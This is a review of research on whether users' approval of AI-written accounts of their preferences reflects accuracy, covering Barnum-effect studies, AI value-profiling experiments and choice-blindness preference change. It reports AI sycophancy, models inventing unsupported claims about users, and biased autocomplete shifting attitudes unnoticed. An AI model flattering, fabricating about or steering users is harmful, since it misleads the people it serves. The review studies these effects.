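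Andersen and Nordvik (2002) replaced the opposite profile with a random one. They showed people arbitrary scores on the five traits and their components, asked how far they agreed, and then gave them the real test. Nordvik and Stokkan (2005), in *Måling av personlighet* ("Measuring personality"), report that people agreed more with a score the closer it was to the one they later obtained. Andersen and Nordvik concluded that the Barnum effect hardly applies to traits this specific. This leaves some doubt because the test came second, and people who had just agreed with a random score may have answered in line with it.

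Nordvik and Stokkan avoided that problem by showing no profile. They asked 40 psychology students to draw the profile they expected to get and then gave them the test. The drawings correlated significantly with the results on 31 of 35 scales. The match was best for neuroticism (0.76) and absent for altruism (−0.15). These students had just attended lectures on the traits, so other people might do worse. They could also look at their drawings while answering, although all said they hadn't been concerned with matching them.

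Together these studies suggest that people know a fair amount about themselves, but that asking them to rate a description's accuracy is a poor way to find out what they know. The studies also limit how much the Barnum effect can explain, because the effect is strongest for sentences that would suit anyone and weaker for those that specify a level of a particular trait.

### Predictions that came from nowhere

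An early experiment with AI as the supposed source used predictions instead of descriptions. In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), 238 people completed sham astrology and personality assessments and played a simulated investment game. They then read predictions about their future investing behaviour that supposedly came from an AI system, astrology and personality psychology. The researchers had invented all the predictions. Half of the participants received positive predictions and half negative ones.

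In a statistical model, the baseline rating for the validity of an AI prediction was 5.10 out of 7. That baseline describes women with a bachelor's degree who received positive predictions, not all participants. Participants rated negative predictions 1.19 points lower, which would put the same group at 3.91, just below the midpoint. Many participants therefore believed the supposed AI when its predictions were positive, but they didn't believe whatever it told them.

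Participants rated the astrological predictions 0.66 points less valid than the AI predictions, and the predictions from personality psychology about as valid as the AI ones. The label evidently mattered, though less than the tone. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also rated its predictions as more valid, by about a third of a point for each standard deviation in attitude.

Participants rated the predictions even higher for personalisation, by 0.23 points, although nothing in them was personal. They had just played a game and answered questions about themselves, and probably assumed that the predictions were based on this. Unlike Ballová Mikušková and Čavojová, Lee and colleagues found no evidence that more analytical people were more sceptical.

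People who believed the AI predictions also tended to believe the other two kinds. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that belief in AI resembles superstition. Acquiescence could also produce part of this pattern. Each person rated all three sources on the same scales, so someone inclined to agree would rate all three highly.

The main limit of the experiment is that nobody received a genuine prediction. Participants might have rated a genuine one at 5.10 too, or at 6.5, and without that comparison the experiment can't show whether their ratings tracked accuracy. Predictions are also harder to judge than preferences. A user who reads that she prefers low-risk funds can think of the ones she bought, but she can't yet check a prediction about how her investments will do next year.

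### Accounts that quote the user

Current language models can write accounts far more specific than Forer's sketch. Most people don't watch any given Bengali television series, so a high base rate can't explain why a viewer accepts a label that names one. Research on specific feedback is fairly encouraging. Dickson and Kelly cite evidence that people can often easily tell true statements about themselves from false ones when the statements are specific. They also cite Marks and Kammann, who noted that students would accept specific but inaccurate feedback, though they didn't rate it very highly.

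Accounts of a user's preferences usually mix specific statements with vague ones, and the specific ones may make the rest more believable. Marks and Kammann suggested that one or two stunningly accurate statements can lead a person to accept everything else. Suppose a memory summary correctly records that a user has a deaf cat and is training for a half marathon, then adds that she values authenticity. The two correct details give her good reason to think the summary is based on her conversations, and she may approve the claim about authenticity because of them. Quotations from her own messages can have the same effect.

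Snyder and Larson had to mislead people into thinking a text was written specifically for them, but a chatbot's summary really is based on the user's conversations, and the user knows it. This gives her some reason to trust the summary, but it can also make her more likely to accept lines the model got wrong, since those lines come from her conversations too.

Flattery is a particular concern because many chatbots learn from people's approval. Researchers call a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear sycophancy. Dickson and Kelly point out that clients can encourage clinicians to write vague, general interpretations by praising these more than accurate, specific ones. A developer who trained a model on users' ratings of its accounts would risk teaching it the same habit.

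The Barnum studies used fixed texts, so they can't show how much a model's tone adds to the approval of its mistakes. A developer could test this by writing the same inference in two tones. For example, "You are careful with money" and "You are reluctant to spend money" could both describe a woman who turned down an expensive holiday. If far more users accepted the first version, their answers would reflect the wording.

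Fluent reasons may also make users more likely to accept an account. Forer's sketch included none, whereas a language model can explain how each conclusion follows from something the user did. The doctoral student in the study by Yun and colleagues gave up his own survey answer after reading one such explanation. But users can also check the reasons they are given. A user who reads that she values thrift because she asked for cheap recipes may remember that the recipes were for her brother.

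### Wrong accounts and empty ones

A user can approve an account that is wrong, or one that is true but gives almost no information about her. In information theory, if a statement is true of a share p of people, learning that it is true of a particular person provides log₂(1/p) bits of information, where one bit is the amount provided by a fair coin toss.

If Forer's students answered accurately, 38 of the 39 were self-critical, so confirming this for one of them provides 0.04 bits of information. Only 12 had unrealistic aspirations, so confirming that provides 1.7 bits. The students who said "yes" to the first statement may all have been right, but Forer learned almost nothing from their answers that he couldn't have guessed before handing out the questionnaire.

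An account of someone's preferences should improve predictions of what she will choose, and a description can be rare without doing that. Having one brown eye and one grey is very unusual, but it doesn't help a film service choose a film. "You enjoy a well-told story" doesn't change the service's predictions. "You prefer slow crime dramas to action films" does, and it improves them if it is right, but if it is wrong it can make them worse than they would be with no profile.

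A woman who accepts her neighbour's profile may be right to, because it may also describe her accurately. This complicates tests that use accounts written about someone else. Greene's question, whether the description would suit other people equally well, can show that an account is too general to be informative. It does little to reveal errors, because a false claim about her can be just as distinctive as a true one.

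## Does endorsement track accuracy when AI accounts are tested?

Testing whether approval tracks accuracy requires measuring both, and two studies from 2026 come closest to doing so. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared people's approval with how well a model predicted their choices, and Yun and colleagues compared it with people's answers to a values survey. In both studies the two measures sometimes did not match, but each study's findings have more than one possible explanation.

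### From a choice of film to a number

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran their experiment twice, once with moral dilemmas and once with 449 people choosing between films. Suppose a participant would rather watch *The Color Purple* than the spoof *Meet the Spartans*. The films differ greatly in emotional depth, one of ten dimensions, so the screen displays "You love emotional depth". If the difference were smaller, it would say "like" instead of "love". The other possible wordings are "are indifferent to", "aren't into" and "prefer to skip".

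The researchers set the boundaries so that each of the five verbs covers about a fifth of the differences their film pairs could produce. As with the dilemmas, the verb reflects the gap between the options, not how strongly she feels.

Each verb stands for a number, which is positive for "love", zero for "are indifferent to" and negative for "prefer to skip". In one group, affirming a statement kept its number and removing it put a zero in its place. In the other group, participants could pick any of the five verbs. For each dimension, the program averaged the numbers over all the trials that had displayed it. It rescaled these averages to the same overall size as the weights it had estimated from the choices alone, and then looked for the weights θ that minimise

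misfit to the choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

Here θ̄ is the averaged feedback, λ sets how strongly the program pulls all the weights towards zero, and μ sets how strongly it pulls them towards the feedback. When μ is zero, the feedback has no effect on the weights.

This method limits what participants can express. A participant in the first group who dislikes action films can only remove the statement "You love action intensity", and removal counts as indifference.

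A participant who affirms every statement also adds no new information. The program derived the statements from her choices, so her averaged feedback is just those choices processed differently. That extra processing might still improve the predictions. The experiment had no group in which the program automatically affirmed its own statements, so we can't tell how much of any improvement came from people's judgment.

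### Better liked, but not always better at predicting

To measure accuracy, the researchers fitted the model, with and without the feedback, to 19 of a person's 20 choices and predicted the remaining one. They repeated this for each choice. At the end of the session, participants also compared two summaries of their preferences, one from each version of the model, and rated one prediction from each.

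The table gives the advantage of the version with feedback. The accuracy columns are in percentage points and the last two are on six-point scales. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Group | People | Accuracy, settings tuned afterwards | Accuracy, settings used in the session | Preference for its summary | Rating of its prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | 146 | +4.5* | +1.8* | +0.47* | +0.43* |
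| Dilemmas, choose a verb | 151 | +2.3* | +1.1 | +0.64* | +0.81* |
| Films, affirm or remove | 151 | −0.7 | +0.1 | +1.07* | +0.70* |
| Films, choose a verb | 146 | +2.6* | +0.5 | +1.37* | +0.52* |

Wojtowicz and colleagues point out the mismatch in the third row, where people who affirmed or removed statements about films clearly preferred the summary that used their feedback, although the feedback did not improve prediction. The study is unlikely to have missed much of a benefit because of a small sample, since the reported effect size implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −2.1 to +0.7 points.

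The mismatch extends beyond that one row under the settings used in the session. The first accuracy column comes from settings that the researchers tuned later to see how well the method could do, and participants never saw summaries made with them. In the session, all four groups preferred the version with feedback, but it predicted significantly better in only one group, by 1.8 points, or about one more correct prediction in every 55 choices. Both film groups also liked the new summaries more than either dilemma group did, but their gains in accuracy were smaller.

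The tuned results for dilemmas look better, but the largest gain, 4.5 points, calls for some caution. An appendix gives an upper limit of 2.5 points for the same group. That estimate kept λ fixed, while the main analysis also tuned λ, and a value that suits the version with feedback may make the version without it less accurate. The paper also doesn't say whether the model excluded a participant's feedback on a choice when predicting that choice. If the feedback was included, the model had information about the answer it was predicting.

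Endorsement did track accuracy in a third group in each experiment, whose participants made the same 20 choices but saw no statements about themselves. The researchers compared a model that used the ten named dimensions with one that used ten random directions. With the settings from the session, the named dimensions predicted choices better by 7.3 points for dilemmas and 4.6 points for films. Participants also rated that model's predictions higher, by 1.46 points for dilemmas and 2.17 for films. So people can tell when one model predicts their choices much better than another, at least when they have given neither model feedback.

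### Blind comparisons and familiar edits

Participants compared the summaries, labelled A and B and placed on random sides, without being told which one used feedback. This prevents people from favouring a summary because the researchers describe it as improved.

Participants could still recognise their own edits. Each summary ranked the ten dimensions in a bar chart. A participant who had repeatedly changed "like" to "prefer to skip" for action films could see which chart put action near the bottom. She might prefer that chart because it describes her taste correctly, or because it repeats what she told the program ten minutes earlier. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. One way to do so would be to give some participants a summary that included another person's edits and see whether they still preferred their own.

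Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that the feedback affected approval more for films because people find it easier to put their taste in films into words. That may be so, but edits about action and humour are probably also easier to recognise later than edits about "tradition adherence".

The ratings of predictions are a weaker test of accuracy than they sound. Each participant saw the option the model expected her to choose highlighted on the screen and was asked "How accurate is our prediction?" without first choosing for herself. Her rating is therefore another endorsement, and the highlighting may have swayed her. She also rated only one prediction from each version, and the two predictions were for different pairs of options.

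Reading the statements could also have changed participants' later choices. The model had to predict the same 20 choices that the statements were based on, and participants in the feedback groups read three statements after each choice. If a participant began to choose emotional films because she had just agreed that she loved emotional depth, the model with her feedback would predict her choices better even if it hadn't described the taste she started with. Even the gains for dilemmas could partly reflect this.

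The lack of improvement for films doesn't prove that people approved of worse descriptions. The summaries described what people like in general, while the film question was "Which movie would you rather watch right now?" Someone who loves serious dramas may still want a comedy on a given evening, so an accurate summary of her tastes could predict her next choice poorly.

### Eighteen out of twenty

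In the study by Yun and colleagues, participants' approval was high but the model's accuracy was low, although the two results concern different things. Eighteen of the 20 participants agreed that their topic graph was accurate, and agreement that it "accurately represented my values" averaged 3.95 out of 5. When the language model answered the values survey on their behalf, however, its answers matched theirs only 30 percent of the time.

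The graph was much easier to get right than the survey. To build it, the model read the chats a few messages at a time and picked out 2,207 main topics, such as "work life balance" and "cheap chicken recipes". Participants could see the messages behind each topic, so they were mostly checking a record of their own conversations, which they could do well. For the survey, the model had to judge how much someone cared about tradition or wealth, often from remarks about something else. Agreement with the graph is therefore weak evidence that participants would have accepted the survey answers.

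The wording may have blurred this difference for the participants too. They had looked at a map of topics but were asked about their values. One participant said that if she kept talking about her job, the AI would form its impression of her from her job, which is only part of her life.

The survey results also look better or worse depending on the measure. The model came within one point of the participant's answer 64 percent of the time, including exact matches. On a six-point scale, random guessing would match exactly 17 percent of the time and come within one point no more than half the time. The model did better than that, but near matches are easy to get when most people give similar answers.

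Self-direction of thought, the freedom to develop one's own ideas, is a good example. The model came within one point for 75 percent of these answers. Yet on a measure of agreement where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.01. Most participants probably rated this value highly, and a model that did the same for everyone would be close most of the time without knowing anything about them. The model did best on humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41). (The percentages for individual values fit 21 sets of answers, not 20, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

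The overall correlation between the model's scores and the participants' own was about 0.58, which the researchers call moderate. Part of this correlation can come from values that people share. Most people rate caring for their friends above having power over others, so a model that predicted the typical person's ranking would do fairly well. Comparing each participant's survey with the model's predictions for someone else would show how much of the correlation comes from shared values and how much from what the model learned about each participant.

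### Answers written in the participant's name

A second test made it harder for participants to approve of everything. They read four answers to each of five questions and rated how much each answer sounded like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The model had written one answer from their chats, one from their survey scores, one from randomly chosen values, and one as their opposite. Participants did not know which was which. Two questions were about wealth and community, and the other three were ones each participant had written to ask a potential friend.

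| The model wrote the answer from | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participants' own questions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 | 77% |
| The participant's survey scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 | 73% |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 | 51% |
| Opposite values | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 | 35% |

The percentages are average ratings, rescaled so that a rating of 1 becomes 0 percent and a rating of 6 becomes 100 percent. The 77 percent figure doesn't mean that 77 percent of participants approved of the answers that were based on their chats.

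These results are some of the best evidence that users' endorsement of an AI account carries information about its accuracy. Participants clearly preferred the answers written for them to the random ones, and the random ones to the opposite ones, without knowing the source. If they had simply agreed with whatever the model produced, all four rows would look alike.

But participants could rate an answer as sounding like them because it expressed their opinion or because it copied their way of writing. The researchers acknowledge this, and participants commented on style more than anything else. One recognised "the exact words" she used. The model saw participants' writing only when it worked from their chats, which gave the chat-based answers an advantage unrelated to participants' values. The answers based on survey scores did nearly as well without it, which suggests that opinion accounted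 for much of the difference between the chat-based answers and the random ones.

Opposite answers are also easy to reject, yet participants did not always reject them. The opposite answers about community and freedom averaged 3.10, where 3 meant "a little like me". One participant gave the highest rating to both an answer based on his chats and its opposite, explaining that "they're not contradictory". He may have been right, since many people value both community and freedom, and an answer praising either will sound partly true to them.

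### Choosing between charts

Participants then made three blind choices between charts of their values. They first compared the chart from their own survey with a reversed version of it, then the model's chart with its reverse, and finally their survey chart with the model's. The reversed charts test whether people can recognise their values in this format. Someone who can't tell her own chart from its reverse can't reliably judge the model's. The paper's main results give the count only for the final comparison, so they don't show how many participants chose the unreversed chart in the first two.

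In the final comparison, 15 participants chose the chart based on their own survey answers and five chose the model's. If they had been guessing, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time, so they probably could tell the charts apart. This result is more consistent with the modest match between the model and the survey than the 18 approvals of the topic graph are. A forced choice may reveal more than asking whether one chart is accurate, because participants can't pick both.

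The five who chose the model's chart had plausible reasons. One was the woman who had misread the survey's questions about leadership. Another thought she had stuck to the middle of the scale because she is Korean, and said she would answer more like the model if she took the survey again. A third said the model had done best on the questions where his honest answer was "it depends".

### After reading the reasons

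Participants saw the model's reason for each of its survey answers only after they had made these choices. The doctoral student who gave up his rating for a secure and stable country did so at this stage, although he had picked his own survey chart when he compared the two charts blind.

The model's only evidence was that he hadn't mentioned the subject, and people seldom tell a friendly chatbot that they want their country to be stable, whether or not they care about it. The survey form made the problem worse because it had no option for "not enough evidence", so the model had to give a number anyway.

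Another participant accepted a low score for a better reason. She had rated caring for nature 5, and the model gave her 2. She decided this was fair because she cared about nature but wasn't doing much for it. Both scores may have been right, hers for what mattered to her and the model's for what she did. If her acceptance counts as an endorsement, it endorses a different claim from the one in the survey.

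Others rejected the model's ratings. The model gave one man 2 out of 6 for wanting to be wealthy, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab, and he called the connection "super forced". Another man had rated himself 2 for wanting power over people, but the model gave him 5 because he enjoyed provoking the chatbot to see how it would react. He said he was only curious. The model gave a woman who had described herself as "embarrassed to exist" the top score for wanting to avoid shame. The screen showed that the model was 95 percent confident, but she kept her own rating of 3 because she didn't much care what other people thought.

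These cases suggest that people question a reason when it cites evidence they can judge for themselves. The man with the kebab knew why he had bought it. The reason given to the doctoral student cited only the fact that he had never raised the subject, so he had no particular remark to dispute. With so few cases this is just a guess, but it would explain why the student found his reason more persuasive than the man with the kebab found his.

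The setting may also have made participants more likely to agree. The researchers recruited them through personal and professional networks and interviewed each one by video call for about an hour and a half. It can be awkward to tell an acquaintance that her software has misunderstood you. By the end, 13 of the 20 believed that AI can understand human values, a much more general claim than any they had checked.

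### When the yardstick may be wrong

If the model and the survey disagree, either could be wrong. The survey records what people say about themselves, so it has many of the same weaknesses as an endorsement. The doctoral student observed that people answer surveys in ways that make them feel better. Another participant hesitated over "secure and stable" because she worried about sounding like a Republican. At least two participants misunderstood questions.

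Survey answers were also inconsistent for some values. The survey asks three questions about each value, and someone who cares about it should give similar answers to all three. A common measure of this consistency, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.88 for stimulation (the taste for novelty and excitement) but only 0.29 for tolerance and 0.18 for self-direction of thought. No account could match such inconsistent answers very closely, so a mismatch is weak evidence about the account's accuracy.

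The model wasn't always consistent either. On the three questions about wealth, its consistency score was −0.12, meaning its answers tended to contradict one another. It apparently distinguished between wanting to be rich, wanting the power that money brings and wanting to show off expensive things, while participants treated these as nearly the same.

Choices avoid some of these problems, since a person doesn't need to understand her own taste to pick a film. But in the experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, the choices came after statements that might have influenced them, and showed only what people wanted at that moment. Neither study measured preferences independently of both the person's self-description and the account's influence.

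Disagreements are still useful because they show researchers where to look for further evidence. If the model rates a value 2 and the person rates it 5, a researcher can look for evidence such as what the person has given up for that value in the past. The mismatch may be the model's error, but some people misread the survey, and some who later change their minds have simply given in rather than corrected a mistake.

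### Claims with nothing behind them

Sun and colleagues tested how often models describe people without evidence in tasks such as writing a dating profile. They gave 12 models three facts about each invented user. On average, 26 percent of the models' claims restated something the user had revealed, and about a third were reasonable inferences from it. Another 10.5 percent relied on stereotypes, and 31 percent had no basis. A person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge model's labels, and the two agreed 95 percent of the time on whether a claim went further than the evidence supported.

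The rates depended heavily on the task. When the models described the user's apartment, 58 percent of their claims lacked support, compared with 27 percent when they chose a birthday gift. Describing an apartment requires details such as furniture, which three facts about someone's job and hobbies don't provide. Letters of recommendation had the largest share of outright invention (40 percent), probably because such letters are expected to praise specific achievements.

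The problem may be less severe for memory summaries and value charts than in these results. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to list what they could infer about a user and cite the evidence, the judge found only 0.7 to 4.6 percent of the inferences incorrect. That request is closer to how a developer would ask for an account of someone's preferences. But a model that makes few errors when it lists its inferences may still invent details when it uses them in a letter, where the user is less likely to check.

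The models' reviews of their own work could not replace outside checking. Qwen3-8B classified 13 percent of its claims as unsupported, while the judge put the figure at 49 percent. Kimi-K2.5 erred in the other direction, with 58 percent against the judge's 43. Across the 12 models, those that classified the fewest of their claims as unsupported tended to make the most unsupported claims (a correlation of −0.60). With so few models, the true correlation could be close to zero, but even then self-review would not help a developer decide which model to trust. It was more useful within a single model. For most models, it identified the responses with the most unsupported claims fairly well, so a developer could use it to decide which claims to check first.

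No real users took part, so the test can't show how many of these claims people would have accepted. It does show how hard a mixed account could be to check, because a user would have to separate things she had said from sensible inferences and from inventions, all written in the same confident tone.

### Other studies that measure both

Very few studies from 2025 and 2026 appear to measure both endorsement and accuracy for AI accounts of real people. Several others contain part of such a test.

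In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (2025), listeners rated profiles that language models had written from the listeners' own histories, along with random profiles. To correct for people who rate everything generously, the researchers subtracted each listener's median rating of the random profiles from their rating of each real one. Listeners rated the real profiles higher, so their approval gave some information about whose taste a profile described.

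Their ratings also depended on which of three models had written the profile, but the period of listening it covered had no detectable effect. The researchers suggest that a model's writing style affects whether people recognise themselves. Alternatively, one model may have described people's taste more accurately. Testing how well each profile predicts what its owner played next would help distinguish these explanations.

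*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) is mainly about language models, but it also tests whether people's ratings fit their questionnaire answers. It uses data from people who filled in questionnaires about their values and personality and rated how similar various responses to realistic situations were to their own. The researchers worked out which values and traits went with which responses in four fifths of the sample, then tested this on the remaining fifth. People gave higher ratings to responses that matched their questionnaire profiles, and chance is a very unlikely explanation (p = .001). Similarity ratings therefore carry some information about people's values and traits, though the p-value doesn't measure how strong the relationship is. Everyone also rated the same responses, so no one was judging an account that claimed to be about them.

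In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), participants received one personality profile from a questionnaire and one from a conversation with a chatbot. They rated both at about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, with no significant difference. These ratings would support the accuracy of the chatbot's profiles if the two profiles agreed, but if they didn't, participants would have approved of conflicting descriptions. Participants who found one profile accurate also tended to find the other accurate. Some may know themselves well and have received two good profiles, but the same pattern would appear if some people tend to give high ratings.

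Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared people's ratings of a text with the changes they then made to it. Participants rated how well an AI's summary of an encyclopedia article suited a given audience, such as busy managers, and then revised it. Developers could make the same comparison with an AI's profile of a user, although these summaries did not describe the participants. If approval is informative, people should make fewer changes to texts they rate highly.

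Summaries that people rated higher tended to keep more of their meaning through the edits, but the link was modest. The correlation was 0.37, so the ratings accounted for about 14 percent of the variation. Some people may have liked a summary and improved it anyway, while others may have disliked one and not bothered to fix it. Gröner and Chiou analysed the work of only 30 of the 64 people who finished. They excluded 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged, which they took as a sign of not taking the task seriously, but some of the 16 may simply have thought the summary was fine.

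## Can approving an account change the preference it describes?

When someone approves an account of her preferences, her preferences may change to match it. Her later choices will then fit the account even if it was false when the system wrote it. If the woman with the dilemmas turns down a newspaper interview a month after agreeing that she values privacy, a developer who checks the account against her choices will count the refusal as evidence for it. But reading that she values privacy may have caused both her agreement and her refusal, so the two may not be independent evidence.

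Overlooking an error in the account does less damage to such a check, because if the user's preference hasn't changed, her next few choices can still expose the mistake.

### Choosing the other face the second time

Researchers can look for this effect simply by asking people in the face-switching procedure to choose again. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, had 40 people pick the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs. For six of the pairs, participants explained their choice while holding a photograph, which in three cases showed the face they had rejected. Later in the session, they chose from all 15 pairs again, without switches.

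People repeated their original choice 93.3 percent of the time when the researchers had handed them the face they chose, but only 56.6 percent of the time when given the other one. When people hadn't noticed the switch, they repeated their original choice 43.8 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. The 56.6 percent figure includes noticed switches and is the fairer comparison, because people may be more likely to miss a switch when they barely prefer either face.

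Chen and Risen showed in 2010 that older studies of whether choosing something makes people like it more had a serious flaw. They had people rate paintings twice and then choose between two of them. Ratings of the painting people later chose tended to rise before they had made the choice. A choice reveals what someone already liked, so a later rating that agrees with it needn't be an effect of choosing. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* explains that researchers can avoid this problem if the supposed choice carries no information about the person's preferences. Switching faces does much the same, since the experimenter decides which choices get a false record. A developer who only observes that users act on the accounts they approved has the same problem as the older studies, because the users may already have had those preferences.

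Participants also looked at the wrong face for longer after a switch, and familiarity can make a face more attractive. In a second experiment, Johansson and colleagues had 20 people hold a rejected face for ten seconds, knowing they had rejected it. They repeated their original choice 78.3 percent of the time, compared with 88.3 percent when they had held the face they preferred. That difference could be due to chance. Among 20 others who experienced switches, the figure fell from 83.3 to 61.6 percent. The researchers conclude that familiarity can't be the mechanism, but the groups were too small to rule out that it caused part of the drop.

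The first experiment also shows how much such influence weakens later choices as evidence. The photograph works like a one-line account, "You prefer this face". People's later choices confirmed a true account 93 percent of the time and a false one 43 percent, a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. Without any influence, they would presumably have confirmed a false account about 7 percent of the time, which is how often they switched to the other face after a true one, and the ratio would have been about 14. For an observer who starts at 50 percent, a confirming choice raises the probability that the account was true to 68 percent with the influence and would raise it to 93 percent without it.

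### How long the shift lasts

In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), Taya, Gupta and colleagues tested whether the effect outlasts the session. They had 32 people in Singapore choose between faces on a computer, which switched five of their choices. Participants rated every face separately about six minutes later, and 25 of them rated the faces again online after about two weeks.

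The researchers measured how much higher people rated the face they had chosen than the one they had rejected. In the first ratings, the gap was 0.91 standard deviations when people had seen and explained their real choice, 0.68 when they had only chosen, and 0.38 when the computer had switched the face. Two weeks later, all three gaps were between 0.54 and 0.58. The switch had weakened people's preferences for a few minutes, but the effect had apparently disappeared by the second ratings. With 25 people, the study could have missed a small remaining effect.

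Even the short-term effect was mild. People rated the rejected face above the chosen one in 23.8 percent of switched pairs and 14.6 percent of the others, a difference that was not significant. Taya and colleagues suggest that the order of the ratings may have exaggerated the effect in the Swedish experiments, where participants always rated the supposedly chosen face first. But the second experiment by Johansson and colleagues had no ratings, so rating order can't explain its result.

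Changes in political opinions lasted longer. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments with 140 and 232 people. Participants marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 policies, such as returning control of Swedish schools to the state. The tablet moved two of their answers to the opposite side of the scale, and the experimenter then went over four answers with them, including those two. Half of the participants only read out their position, while the others also explained it. Everyone could change an answer by pressing a button, and people corrected about half of the altered ones. They rated the same policies again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later.

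The table shows how far opinions had moved towards the altered answer on a 100-point scale. The figures combine the coefficients from the researchers' joint analysis of both experiments.

| What the participant did with the altered answer | Shift after a few minutes | Shift after about a week |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected it, without giving reasons | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Corrected it, in the group that gave reasons | 3.9 | 1.7 |
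| Accepted it, without giving reasons | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Accepted it and gave reasons | 30.3 | 20.2 |

Explaining a false answer may have less effect than the table suggests. Giving reasons added about 10 points, and the difference was still there a week later, but that comparison covers only the altered answers participants accepted. Participants were randomly assigned to give reasons, but they chose which answers to correct. Those who gave reasons corrected somewhat more of the alterations, so the ones they accepted may have concerned the policies they cared about least. When the researchers included every altered answer, giving reasons added only about 3 points, which could be chance. People who spoke for longer about an altered answer they had accepted also didn't shift any further.

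The overall effect of the alterations doesn't have this weakness. All altered answers together moved about 12 or 13 points further than unaltered ones within minutes. After a week, the difference was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. The published percentages imply that about 26 percent of altered opinions were on the other side of the midpoint a week later, compared with 12 to 17 percent of unaltered ones. Most opinions therefore stayed on the same side despite the false record, but the effect on the rest was large enough to distort a test of an account's accuracy. These experiments followed participants for no longer than about a week.

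### Memories of a film

In *Self-delivered misinformation*, Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017) combined choice blindness with the misinformation effect, in which false information received after an event changes people's memory of it. They showed 54 people a four-minute film of a kidnapping and asked how far they agreed with statements such as "The older man wears glasses". The researchers secretly altered three of each person's answers and then discussed them with the person.

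Participants left 39 percent of the altered answers uncorrected. On a second questionnaire in the same session, 68 percent of their answers on these points had moved towards the alteration, including changes to "don't know". Of the unaltered answers, 19 percent had changed at all. Some people may have remembered the film correctly but wanted to stay consistent with what they had just told the researchers.

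When participants corrected an altered answer by marking the scale again, they didn't always return to their original answer. Of the new marks, 64 percent were closer to the altered answer than the original had been, and only 17 percent matched the original exactly. This may partly reflect imprecision, because a person whose first mark was at the very end of the scale could miss it only toward the altered answer. But it may also mean that a user who corrects a wrong line in her profile ends up with a preference closer to that line than the one she had before she read it.

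Stille and colleagues also describe an experiment on eyewitnesses by Sagana and colleagues that found no lasting effect. A day after researchers misreported participants' choices from a set of photographs, only two of 37 participants picked someone different, and neither picked the person in the false report. But participants in Sagana and colleagues' experiments had accepted at most 6 percent of the false reports, so there were few accepted reports that could have affected later choices.

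People can also come to believe a false statement about themselves without a switched choice. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, researchers falsely told 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe it after first denying it. This method resembles reading someone else's account of oneself more than a switched choice does.

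Researchers disagree about why preferences change. Johansson and colleagues favour self-perception, the idea that people work out what they like partly from what they believe they have chosen. *The right face at the wrong place* lists other possibilities, including cognitive dissonance (discomfort at holding conflicting beliefs) and a wish to be consistent. The explanation matters for AI accounts. If people are learning about themselves from a false record, their private choices should change too, whereas those choices shouldn't change much if people only want to look consistent to an experimenter.

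### Writing with an opinionated assistant

None of these experiments asked people to approve an AI's description of their preferences and then measured what they preferred afterward. The closest evidence involving AI comes from studies of writing assistants, whose suggestions people accept as their own words.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,582 people, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. As participants wrote about a social issue, an AI assistant suggested sentence endings that favoured one side. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey afterwards, participants' attitudes had moved towards the side the AI favoured, and most of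 them were unaware of the bias.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent their attitudes from shifting, and that the suggestions had a stronger effect than giving people written arguments. Adopting suggested words may therefore influence people more than the arguments alone would. Because the survey followed the writing task, it can't show whether the new attitudes lasted.

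In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied people writing with an AI assistant that took a side on whether social media is good for society. They interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text, and they judged suggestions by whether they agreed with them. But they often began judging before they had finished thinking of their own ideas. Topics the AI suggested were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly.

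An account could slant someone's picture of herself even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a woman has avoided publicity on three occasions and sought it on three others. If her profile lists only the occasions when she avoided it, and she is asked to confirm each one, she will honestly say yes to all three. She may come away thinking that she is more private than she is.

People also approve text that others read as stronger than what they wrote themselves. In the main study of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, writers were told to edit an AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23 percent of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63 percent of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI rated the writers'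 political stance as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. The AI may have overstated the writers' views or expressed them more fully than they could. The study measured readers' impressions, so it doesn't show whether the writers' opinions changed.

### What personalised models have changed so far

A chatbot that remembers its users might influence them more than one that doesn't. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. In one group, the chatbot kept no information between sessions. In another, it received summaries of earlier conversations, and in a third, it received a persona that a language model had written from the participant's answers to a long questionnaire.

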